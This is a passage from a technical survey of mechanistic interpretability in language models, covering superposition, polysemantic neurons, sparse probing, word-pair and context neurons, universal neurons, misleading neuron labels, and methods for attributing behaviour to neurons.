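| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.75, 0) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.75) | (0, 0.25, 0.25) |

Removing unit 1 eliminates feature 1 and reduces the others to 0.75. Removing unit 2 leaves feature 1 unchanged but makes features 2 and 3 give identical outputs. A researcher who tested only feature 1 would conclude that unit 2 does nothing, although only unit 2 distinguishes features 2 and 3.

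Deleting unit 1 is also the cleanest possible way to remove feature 1, because the unit's axis happens to be that feature's direction. Even so, the other two features lose a quarter of their strength. In the king-and-queen table, someone could subtract the female direction without changing number, because the two directions were at right angles. In this model the directions overlap, so removing exactly one feature's direction still weakens the others. Edits to real language models need their own tests.

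The hidden units in this example are not MLP neurons, because no nonlinearity acts on $h$. As in the residual stream, rotating $W$ doesn't change the intact network's output, but it does change the effect of deleting a unit. If all three directions are rotated by 45 degrees, deleting unit 1 reduces feature 1 to 0.5 instead of removing it, while feature 3 stays at 0.93. When feature 2 is the input, the output is weak, and it is larger for feature 1 (0.18) than for feature 2 (0.07).

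### When sharing pays

The simplest case of sharing is two features in one dimension, with directions 1 and −1. Shi and colleagues work it out for features that are either 0 or 1. Suppose each is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. Sharing fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the network misses both, so the expected squared error is $2p^2$. If the network instead drops one feature and always outputs its average, the expected squared error is $p(1-p)$. Sharing gives a smaller error whenever $p$ is below 1/3. At $p = 0.01$, the error is about 50 times smaller.

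Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a similar problem, varying how often the features were active and how important the second was relative to the first. The network either ignored the second feature, stored both in the same dimension, or gave the dimension to the second alone. The outcome changed abruptly as these factors varied, which they call a *phase change*. As sparsity rises, meaning features are active less often, the loss of one arrangement drops below that of another, so the best solution switches from one to the other. On dense data, a network with two dimensions for five features kept only the two most important, at right angles. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, in a pentagon.

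Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, study how a network divides a limited number of dimensions among its features. In their simplified model, features share dimensions only if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. A feature that equals +1 or −1 with total probability $p$, and is otherwise zero, has a kurtosis of $1/p$, so here too it must be absent more than two thirds of the time to share. Even then, the most important features get whole dimensions, the least important get none, and those in between share.

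Superposition depends on how rare and how important a feature is, not on whether it is simple or high-level. High-level features do tend to be rarer, which Elhage and colleagues suggest is why InceptionV1, an image classifier, has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers. But "this text is in French" is a fairly abstract feature that is also common, so it could well have its own neuron. Telling the German "die" from the English "die" is simple, but each such distinction is rarely needed, and Elhage and colleagues think distinctions like this may be why neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are so polysemantic. If superposition is the main cause, the rule that single neurons hold simple features and groups hold high-level ones should have many exceptions in both directions.

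### Features that occur together

The calculations so far assume independent features, but real features occur in groups, like fur, ears and eyes in pictures of animals. When Elhage and colleagues made features always occur together, the toy network tended to put them at right angles. With less room, it put them in similar directions, and with even less, it represented only their sum, in a single direction. It put features that never occurred together in opposite directions, where ReLU removes the interference. With two groups of ten features in ten dimensions, features within each group were nearly perpendicular, and the overlap was between features from different groups.

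This would explain why polysemantic neurons respond to concepts that seem unrelated. Legal citations and cake recipes, for example, can share a neuron because they rarely appear in the same passage.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that this picture is incomplete for realistic data. They trained the toy network on lists recording which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so the network gave them overlapping directions. This interference was useful because "December" then helped to reconstruct "Christmas". With 1,000 hidden dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle, as they do in some language models.

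Related words clustered most clearly when the hidden layer was small, or when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain the effect of weight decay by comparing the total squared weight that each solution needs. Giving every feature a direction of length 1 and filtering out the interference needs about one per feature, or 10,000 here, while using the correlations needs only about one per dimension, or 1,000. Most of this did not show up in the 2022 experiments because their correlated pairs had no broader pattern for the network to use.

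*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where concepts' directions overlap only for lack of space, from structural interference, where they overlap because the concepts go together. If the interference is incidental, deleting "December" slightly damages unrelated concepts. Structural interference means the deletion damages "Christmas" and "winter" instead, and this damage is larger and easier to mistake for successful removal.

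### Computing with shared neurons

MLP layers compute new features as well as passing on old ones, and their neurons apply a nonlinearity. To model such neurons, Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, using five neurons for ten features. On dense data, each neuron represented one feature. At intermediate sparsity, the three most important features kept their own neurons, and the other two neurons shared three more features. When features were active less than about 4% of the time, each one corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons make exactly ten pairs. In that last network, you would need to see both neurons in a pair fire to tell which feature was present.

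Copying the input doesn't really require a ReLU, however, and if the hidden neurons had a bias, training pushed them into the positive range, where ReLU has no effect. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute absolute values, which does require a ReLU. Since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, a network without sharing needs two neurons per feature, so the 40 neurons they used could handle only 20 of the 100 features. When features were active at least 30% of the time, every neuron served only one. At 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic. In between, some neurons were shared and others were dedicated to one feature, mostly the most important ones. Many neurons had one large weight and several small ones, so they would seem to have a single meaning to anyone who checked only their strongest activations.

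Elhage and colleagues also traced how some of the shared neurons worked. Suppose one neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b/2)$, and adds half its activation to the output for $|a|$ and twice its activation to the output for $|b|$. If $b = -1$ and $a = 0$, the activation is 0.5, which adds the correct 1 to $|b|$ and a small error of 0.25 to $|a|$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, the activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to $|a|$ but a large error of 4 to $|b|$. A second neuron therefore inhibits the output for $|b|$ whenever $a$ is positive, and the final ReLU sets any negative result to zero. Ablating the second neuron would make the network produce a false output for $|b|$ whenever $a$ is present, rather than delete a feature.

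*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a layer as computing in superposition if it has fewer neurons than output features. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that uses superposition to check, for every pair of yes-or-no features, whether both are active. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs and subtracts 1, so it fires only if at least two of its inputs are active. To check for "capital" and "Texas" together, one averages all the neurons connected to both. If "Texas" and "river" are active instead, a minority of these neurons fire by mistake because they are also connected to "river". The construction deliberately spreads each concept over many neurons, and no neuron is dedicated to a single concept.

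The guarantee is only useful for enormous networks, because the required width grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. For a million inputs, that factor alone is about 25 billion.

Computing features also takes more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose result Shi and colleagues review, consider a network that must be able to output any given list of $N$ such pairs in any order. There are $N!$ possible orders, so specifying one takes about $N \log N$ bits. A layer with $m$ neurons on each side has about $m^2$ weights, so if each weight holds a few bits, $m^2$ must be at least about $N \log N$. A layer can therefore store a number of features that is exponential in its width, but in this setting it can compute only about the square of its width. A network that needs only one particular list might need fewer neurons.

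### Does training find such solutions?

These constructions show what weights could do, but it has been harder to show that training produces such weights. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 separate inputs. The network got a lower loss than it would have by handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then found that this advantage was an artifact of the set-up, which had mixed the inputs into the targets. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

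In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the quirk and changed the loss from the squared error to the fourth power of the error. This change can alter which network has the lower loss. In a hypothetical example, one network has an error of 0 on half its features and 1 on the other half, while another has an error of 0.8 on all of them. The first network has the lower average squared error (0.5 against 0.64), but the second has the lower average fourth power (0.41 against 0.5).

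When trained on squared error, the network learned half of the 100 features and ignored the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the solution that learned only half. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron was shared by 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations for one feature onto the neurons of another, the network's top output was the other feature every time. The network identified a feature by which neurons were active, and how strongly they were active hardly mattered.

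This is probably the cleanest trained example of a concept represented by a group of neurons. But the network has only one layer and was trained with a loss that nobody uses for language models, so we can't infer from it how common such codes are in practice.

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), by the same two researchers, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, looks for signs of computation in superposition in real language models. When successive layers compute with overlapping features, small errors build up, so theory predicts that the network has to suppress them while letting true features through. The researchers disturbed a model's activations, measured how the effect depended on the way the disturbance was divided among features, and summarised the result with an exponent $p$. If $p = 2$, a disturbance of 0.71 along each of two features has the same effective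 size as a disturbance of 1 along a single feature, because $(0.71^2 + 0.71^2)^{1/2} = 1$. If $p = 4$, the divided disturbance has an effective size of only 0.84, which would mean that the model damps errors spread over many features.

A model with $p = 2$ can't favour more directions than it has dimensions, so superposition needs a larger exponent. The measured $p$ was above 2 for three kinds of likely feature directions, including those learned by a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary). For random directions and principal components, $p$ was about 2. These results match the theory's predictions, but they are indirect evidence because they show that the model favours some directions without showing what it computes with them.

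The theory also implies that evidence that looks more direct can mislead. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni's group showed that a wide enough layer with suitable *random* weights already lets a weighted sum read off the "and" of any two inputs. A researcher could therefore find "capital and Texas" in a layer that never learned it, even if no later layer uses it.

### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

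Researchers observed polysemantic neurons before they proposed superposition, which is only one explanation for them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea that one neuron might respond to several features back to Hinton in 1981, and notes that neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon mixed selectivity.

Alternatively, the features may be few enough to be perpendicular but not line up with the neurons, like plural and female in the mixed coordinates of the king-and-queen table. Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that this can happen even in a layer with a privileged basis. The nonlinearity makes alignment useful, but separating two features may help little if they rarely occur together. Sometimes mixing is the natural way to do a calculation. Since $xy = \tfrac14(x+y)^2 - \tfrac14(x-y)^2$, a layer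 that has to multiply two quantities might well have neurons for their sum and difference.

Features can also share neurons by chance. According to Shi and colleagues, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that random starting weights can lead several features to share a neuron, and that training doesn't always separate them, even when the network has more neurons than features. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs would share a neuron.

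In a *nonlinear code*, features don't correspond to fixed directions. The same neurons might represent one thing when weakly active and another when strongly active. Any search for directions would fail on such a code, but a failed search doesn't prove that the code is nonlinear. In the two-features-in-one-dimension example, no weighted sum explains more than half of either feature's variance, however sparse the features are, even though a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

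A concept may also be spread out because it consists of independent parts, as "queens" does. Several neurons may also do the same job, perhaps because this redundancy makes the network robust to noise during training.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Superposition | The layer has more readable features than neurons, and unrelated features disturb each other when they occur together |
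| Rotated features | One rotation gives every feature its own axis, with no interference left |
| Chance collisions | Features share neurons even though other neurons are free, and different ones share after retraining from a new seed |
| Nonlinear code | The activations for two features together are not the sum of those for each alone, or a change in strength changes the meaning |
| Independent parts | Each neuron has one meaning that recurs in other concepts, so ablating the plural neuron also harms "kings" |
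| Redundancy | Any one neuron of the group is enough, and the concept disappears only when all of them are gone |

Ablating a single neuron rarely shows whether a concept is spread by redundancy or by superposition. In the 50-neuron network, each superposed feature has five to seven neurons, so losing one might weaken it only a little, as it would if the neurons were redundant. A better test is to keep one neuron and ablate the others in the group. A redundant neuron still identifies the concept, but a neuron from a superposed code could indicate any of about eleven features. Training with an activation function that encourages features to align with neurons, such as Anthropic's SoLU, could fix rotated features, but it can't give every feature its own neuron when there are more features than neurons.

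People can also be wrong when they judge a neuron to be polysemantic. To someone without the concept of a mammal, a neuron that fires for whales, bats and people would seem to respond to unrelated things.

Overlap is unavoidable in some parts of a language model. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has about 65 tokens for every dimension of its residual stream. Shi and colleagues review work by Liu and colleagues (2025), who derived from a toy model that the loss due to such overlap should fall in proportion to 1/width. In open language models, Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. But these results apply to the matrix that produces the token scores. For the MLP neurons, Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes.

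## Do single neurons hold simple features and groups hold high-level ones?

In toy networks, a feature gets its own neuron if it is common or important enough, whether it is simple or abstract. If language models follow the same rule, simple but individually rare features, such as a particular pair of words, should be spread across several neurons, and abstract but common ones, such as the language of a text, should often have their own neuron. Both would be exceptions to the claim that single neurons hold simple features and groups hold high-level ones. Researchers have found examples of both since 2023.

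### Probing with a limited number of neurons

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's activations. If it can use every neuron in a layer, its success doesn't reveal whether the information is in one neuron or in thousands. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, therefore used *k-sparse probes*, which can use at most $k$ neurons. Such a probe computes

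$$s = b + \sum_{i \in S} c_i h_i, \qquad |S| \le k,$$

and predicts that the property is present if $s$ is positive. Here $S$ is a set of neurons and $h_i$ are their activations, while training sets the weights $c_i$ and the constant $b$. With $k = 1$, the probe is just a threshold on one neuron.

Trying every possible $S$ takes too long, so Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts. The simplest takes each neuron's average activation on text with the property, subtracts its average on text without it, and keeps the $k$ neurons with the largest differences. The slowest searches for the best set and, given enough time, can prove that no other set is better.

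They ran the probes on seven Pythia models (open models from the research group EleutherAI) with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. They probed for more than 100 features, including human languages, programming languages, parts of speech, capitalisation, compound words and facts about people.

The main score was F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of true cases it finds) as $2PR/(P+R)$. For example, if a probe for French picks out 90 of 100 French passages and 30 of 900 other passages, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.9 and its F1 is about 0.82. The table gives the average F1 in the best layer for each model and feature.

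| Method of choosing neurons | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Largest difference in average activation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Largest weights in a probe on many neurons | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Search for the best set | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

One well-chosen neuron did far better than a random one, and seven more added only 0.06 to 0.09. That is a lot of information for single neurons to have if concepts usually need large groups. But the random neurons improved by 0.18 over the same range, so a score that rises with $k$ is weak evidence for a dedicated group. (The random neurons may also have been better than average, because Gurnee and colleagues first cut each layer down to the 1,024 neurons with the largest differences.)

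A probe may also score higher with more neurons because the concept has several parts. The researchers found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. A probe for "living female soccer player" might therefore do badly with one neuron and well with three, even if each of the three had a single clear meaning.

Two kinds of features did not fit into a few neurons. The first was whether a factual statement had a false ending. The probe's accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the probe detected something like confusion at an unexpected ending instead of falsehood, so the result may not show a high-level concept spread over a large group. The second was whether a token has a particular prefix or suffix, which is a very simple feature. They attribute this to the token's embedding,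 which already contains the information, so no neuron has to compute it.

### Word pairs in the early layers

"Social security" means something that neither "social" nor "security" means alone, and the model receives it as two tokens. Gurnee and colleagues took 21 such pairs and looked for neurons that respond to the pair but not to either word when it is paired with a different one. Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors", to "International Coven" and to part of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

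The researchers then added up the activations of three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responded to other things, sometimes more strongly, but the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 2 on "social security", while "prime factors" gives the first neuron 3 and the others 0. The first neuron is more active on "prime factors", but the sums are 6 for "social security" and 3 for "prime factors", so only "social security" passes a threshold of 5. Hinton and colleagues' 1986 model of reading identified words in much the same way, by the overlap in what its units responded to.

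Word pairs are well suited to superposition. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, far too many for one neuron each, but only one pair can end at any token. The three toy features that shared two hidden units interfered only when two were active together, and two word pairs can't be active together. Each pair is also either present or absent, so the model doesn't have to distinguish a weak "social security" from a strong "prime factors".

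Some evidence suggests that this kind of sharing is concentrated early in the model. A neuron that ignores partial matches needs large input weights and a strongly negative constant, and Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the layers. The evidence is indirect because they derived the pattern from a model of storage in the residual stream, and other causes could produce the same weights.

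### Do early layers have neurons for single words?

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) came to nearly the opposite view of early layers. They studied Meta's OPT models, which have up to 66 billion parameters and use ReLU, so a neuron is either active or exactly zero. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never became active on over 20 million tokens of varied text. Their inference was close to the common claim that early layers have spare neurons and can give simple patterns their own, while later layers have too many fine-grained meanings to do so.

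Some neurons did detect single words. To count as a token detector, a neuron had to respond to a group of at most five tokens, be active at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared, and have at least 95% of its activity come from them. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, and most of them responded to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". The detectors in each layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers covered different tokens, so together they covered more than 10,000.

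The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, so detecting single words takes far fewer neurons than detecting pairs. The models also differed in size and activation function. The 5,351 token detectors are less than half a percent of the roughly 1.2 million neurons in the lower half of the largest OPT model, so they are real but unusual. Voita and colleagues showed that neurons in the later layers are active more often, but abstract concepts could still have neurons of their own.

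### The 2026 bigram test

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, extended the word-pair test to newer models and 1,500 pairs, or *bigrams*. For each pair, they collected 1,600 passages that contain it, 800 with only the first word and 800 with only the second. They then compared the best single neuron with the best single feature of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP layer. (An MLP neuron in these models multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. The researchers counted the two signs as separate units.)

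They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a random passage with the pair gets a higher score than a random passage without it. In each of the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters, one neuron averaged an AUC of 0.85 to 0.89 and eight neurons averaged 0.98 to 0.99. A single transcoder feature averaged 0.96 to 0.99.

A probe can score well using a neuron that mostly responds to something else, so Shabalin and Piotrowski added a stricter test. They found the passage of web text that activated the selected unit most strongly and checked whether it contained the target pair.

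| Model | Unit | Pairs for which the top passage contained the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder feature | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Neuron | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Transcoder feature | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neuron | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Neuron in an expert | 20.1% |

Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each of its layers contains 128 small MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only eight of them. The experts in one layer have about 90,000 neurons in total, compared with 10,240 in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. This result is consistent with the theory of superposition, which predicts that having more neurons should leave more of them free for rare features. The model's choice of experts may also contribute to the result, because a neuron can respond only to tokens that reach its expert.

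Scores near zero show that these ordinary models almost never have a neuron whose strongest trigger is one of the pairs, even though few features are simpler than two words in a row. The neurons could still contain information about the pairs. The three "social security" neurons from 2023 would fail this check too, because each responds more strongly to something else.

The transcoder's success also depends heavily on how researchers train it. A different transcoder for Qwen 3 4B had a similar AUC but passed the check for only 2.6% of pairs. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain how far the original model represents the features for pairs that transcoders find. On 113 mostly broader tasks, such as recognising sentiment or programming languages, single neurons did at least as well on average as single transcoder features.

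### Languages and other contexts

The language of a text is a property of the whole passage, so it's a good test of whether single neurons can track high-level features. Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and looked for the neuron that best predicted the passage's language, programming language or source. An average can't distinguish a neuron that responds to French in general from one that responds only to French nouns, so they also recorded activations token by token. Some neurons, mostly in middle layers, were active on nearly all tokens in one context and almost nowhere else. A neuron in the model with 1 billion parameters responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

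They then set the French neuron to zero throughout. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average and left other languages nearly unaffected. In this model, a single neuron both detects a high-level property and clearly affects a whole class of outputs. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one French neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%, so the model hardly depended on that neuron even though it still detected French.

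Superposition theory offers a reason for dedicated context neurons. A feature such as "this text is French" is active at every token of a French passage, alongside other features. If it shared neurons with them, it would interfere constantly, whereas a word-pair feature would interfere only briefly. The model also recognises French by adding up many small clues, so the feature's strength varies more than a word pair's, which makes it harder to separate from other features in the same neurons.

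The results were less clear for facts about people. The largest Pythia model had neurons that predicted whether a named person was a man or a woman, and whether that person was alive. Ablating such neurons one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about a person's gender, their occupation or whether they were alive. Either the model had already computed the fact elsewhere, or other neurons could provide the same information.

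Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but the trend varied by feature. The number changed little for parts of speech and compound words. Some facts and contexts had a single neuron that detected them well only in larger models. Other features seemed to split into more specific ones. For example, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model could have separate neurons for different uses of all capitals, such as abbreviations, constants in code and shouting on the internet. A probe for "all capitals" would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron was more specific.

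### Context neurons in the very first layer

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) found neurons that respond to context in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, mostly by reading the weights. The studies from 2023, by contrast, might suggest that models deal with words first and contexts later.

The method builds on the 2021 formula for the input to a first-layer neuron, in which only the attention weights depend on the rest of the text. An attention weight is one token's score divided by the total for all tokens so far. Some heads spread their attention over hundreds of tokens and are fairly indifferent to which tokens they are, so that total stays about the same from text to text. Gibson measured the totals for six such heads on a single "calibration" text and then treated them as constants. What remains is close to a weighted count of words:

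$$\text{contribution of the context to neuron } j \approx \sum_i p_i \, c_j(t_i),$$

where $p_i$ depends only on the position of token $t_i$, and $c_j(t_i)$ is a number that one can look up for every token in the vocabulary.

Sorting the vocabulary by this number shows what kind of text pushes a neuron up or down. For neuron 704, the top of the list includes "favour", "Labour", "BBC" and "Melbourne", and the bottom includes "color", "mom", "Texas" and "baseball". The neuron separates Commonwealth from American English, though it was never active on the calibration text. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or code. Across 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between the estimated and true contributions was 0.95. The estimate was less accurate for the Bible, where common words such as "the" appear at unusual rates.

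Gibson found hundreds of such neurons, which is hard to reconcile with a strict progression from simple features in early layers to high-level ones later. However, a weighted count of words is a fairly crude way to detect context. The analysis also keeps the current token fixed as "the", so it doesn't rule out that the same neurons also respond to particular words.

### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

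In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that reappear when the same model is retrained from a new random seed, rather than starting from a list of concepts. They reasoned that such neurons were likely to have clear meanings. They recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens in five versions of GPT-2 trained from different seeds, and found the most correlated neuron in each of the other versions. They averaged these correlations, then subtracted the result of comparing the neuron with random mixtures of the other versions' neurons. They called a neuron *universal* if the difference was above 0.5.

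In one copy of the medium-sized GPT-2, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in a small Pythia model and 4.2% in the smallest GPT-2. The universal neurons usually had clear interpretations and fell into families:

- Neurons for a single word or part of a word, mainly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there was a neuron that responded to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens beginning with it.
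- Neurons for a token's position in the text, mainly in the first three layers.
- Neurons for the previous token, such as one that is active after a comma, most often in layers 4 to 6 of 24.
- Neurons for grammatical features such as plurals, negation and verb forms, at all depths.
- Neurons for topics and contexts, such as medical abstracts, places in Canada or text that isn't in English.

Among the clearest neurons, some are simple and some are high-level, and a neuron's depth in the model only partly predicts which kind it is. In the later layers, most universal neurons are easier to describe by their outputs. From about halfway through the model, more and more neurons raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Near the end, many neurons lower the scores of such a set instead.

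Some neurons don't represent a concept, either simple or high-level. One such neuron in the last layer barely changes which tokens have the highest scores, but adds a large vector to the residual stream. The final rescaling step then shrinks everything else, which makes the model's prediction less confident. Other neurons switch an attention head on or off by controlling how much it attends to the first token.

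Gurnee and colleagues took the low share of universal neurons as more evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for most behaviours. That may be too pessimistic, since a neuron can have a clear meaning without a close counterpart in another model. If one model has a neuron for all sports and another has one for each sport, the correlations between their neurons could be low even though a person could label every neuron.

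There is also evidence that universal neurons are important despite being rare. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed them through training and found that they appear early, become more common and mostly stay universal, especially in later layers. Setting their outputs to zero changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing the non-universal neurons, which had very little effect. If non-universal neurons make up nearly all of a model, as the 2024 counts imply, this result is remarkable and deserves replication.

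### How a neuron's label can mislead

Many of these findings rely on someone naming a neuron after reading the texts that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that this method can be badly misleading. Its "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final output for a sentence, not MLP neurons. The questions from the website Quora that most activated coordinate 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, while those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

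The researchers labelled the top ten sentences for 25 coordinates, each on one or more datasets. They found a pattern in 80% of these sets, and an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across the datasets. Random directions had patterns in 82% of sets, so single coordinates were no more meaningful than random mixtures of coordinates. Random sets of sentences had a pattern only 14% of the time, so most of the patterns were probably real. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so the pattern for a direction can differ between datasets.

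MLP neurons are more likely to be individually meaningful than these coordinates because they have a privileged basis. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best random mixtures, the neurons were better at detecting word pairs. But labels for MLP neurons can also be misleading.

A neuron's top examples cover only a small part of its range. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten passages for each of two neurons and had it decide which neuron another passage belonged to. When the ten passages were those that activated each neuron most strongly, the model did about as well as it did with transcoder features. When they came from across each neuron's whole range, accuracy fell noticeably for neurons and by less for transcoder features. A label based on top examples describes the cases in which the neuron adds most to the residual stream, but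 there may be many more weak activations that it doesn't describe.

The choice of comparison text can also make a neuron look more selective than it is. Suppose a neuron is active on all 100 tokens in paper titles and on 1% of 100,000 other tokens. A test with 100 tokens of each kind would contain about one false positive, for a precision of 99%. The full text contains 1,000 false positives, so the precision is 9%. Gurnee and colleagues found a milder case in a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 was above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the others were on section headings.

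A neuron's label can be too narrow or wrong. Neurons that seemed to detect players of particular sports were active on almost any word related to the sport, except the one for ice hockey players, which appeared to be a neuron for Canada.

Even a correct description of what activates a neuron can mislead readers about how it affects the output. Voita and colleagues found that over 80% of token detectors add a vector that points away from the tokens they detect. One neuron that responds to "school" raises the scores of "girl", "boy" and "district", and lowers those of "school" and "schools". It seems to replace information about the current word with guesses about the next one. Ablating this neuron to make a model mention schools less might make it mention them more.

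The late neurons that lower the scores of years are similar. Gurnee and colleagues noticed in 2024 that these neurons are far more active when the next token is a year. They suggest that several imperfect neurons push the score up or down and together estimate how likely a year is. If so, each neuron has a clear label, but the prediction still depends on the group.

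## How are the neurons behind a behaviour found, and how many are there?

Researchers use sparse probes to look for neurons that detect a chosen concept. But a model may hardly depend on a neuron that detects a concept well, as with the French neuron in the largest Pythia model. To find the neurons behind a behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is", researchers mostly either group neurons that tend to be active on the same inputs, or estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output and keep the largest contributors.

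### Neurons that are active together

The reasoning behind grouping, as Sajjad and colleagues describe it, is that if several neurons learn the same concept, their activations should form a cluster. A common measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation. Let $d_{ik}$ be the difference between neuron $i$'s activation on example $k$ and its average activation. Its correlation with neuron $j$ is

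$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k d_{ik}\,d_{jk}}{\sqrt{\sum_k d_{ik}^2 \;\sum_k d_{jk}^2}}.$$

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) applies this to MLP neurons that seem to respond to semantic roles, such as who did something and to whom. It measures grouping as the average correlation between neurons for the same role minus the average between neurons for different roles. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) uses correlations to cluster neurons that affect the probabilities of rare tokens. The clustering starts with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the spread within clusters.

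The correlation formula doesn't use the model's output, so neurons can be highly correlated without having the same effect on it. In a made-up example, neuron A responds to nouns with a plural "s" and raises the score of "are" relative to "is". Neuron B responds to manufactured objects and has no effect on the verb. Neuron C responds to number words above one and has exactly the same effect on the verb as A.

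| Text so far | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The cars | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Three sheep | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Five deer | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| One sheep | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One deer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between A and B is 1, and the correlation between A and C is −0.5. Clustering would therefore group A with B and leave out C, although A and C are the neurons that produce agreement. The result also depends on the choice of text. Adding "One key", which activates only B, lowers the correlation between A and B to 0.73.

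Even when all the neurons in a cluster respond to the same concept, it is unclear how many of them the model needs. Sajjad and colleagues note that researchers also treat highly correlated neurons as redundant, in which case the model might need only one.

### Estimating a neuron's effect

*Activation patching* measures a neuron's effect directly by replacing its activation with the value it has on another input, running the rest of the model and seeing how the output changes. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so patching each neuron separately would take about 459,000 runs for one position in one prompt.

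Using gradients takes much less computation. Let $m$ be the quantity of interest, such as the score of "are" minus the score of "is". One backward pass through the model gives the rate at which $m$ changes with each neuron's activation. Multiplying that rate by $\Delta v = v(x) - v(x')$, the difference between the neuron's activations on the original text $x$ and the altered text $x'$, estimates the neuron's effect on $m$.

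The estimate can be badly wrong if the effect isn't proportional to the activation. Suppose $m$ rises with $v$ until both reach 1, and then stays at 1. If $v$ is 3 on the original text and 0 on the altered one, the neuron's real effect is 1. But the gradient at $v = 3$ is 0, so the estimate is also 0.

*Integrated gradients* fixes this by averaging the gradient over the whole path between the two activations:

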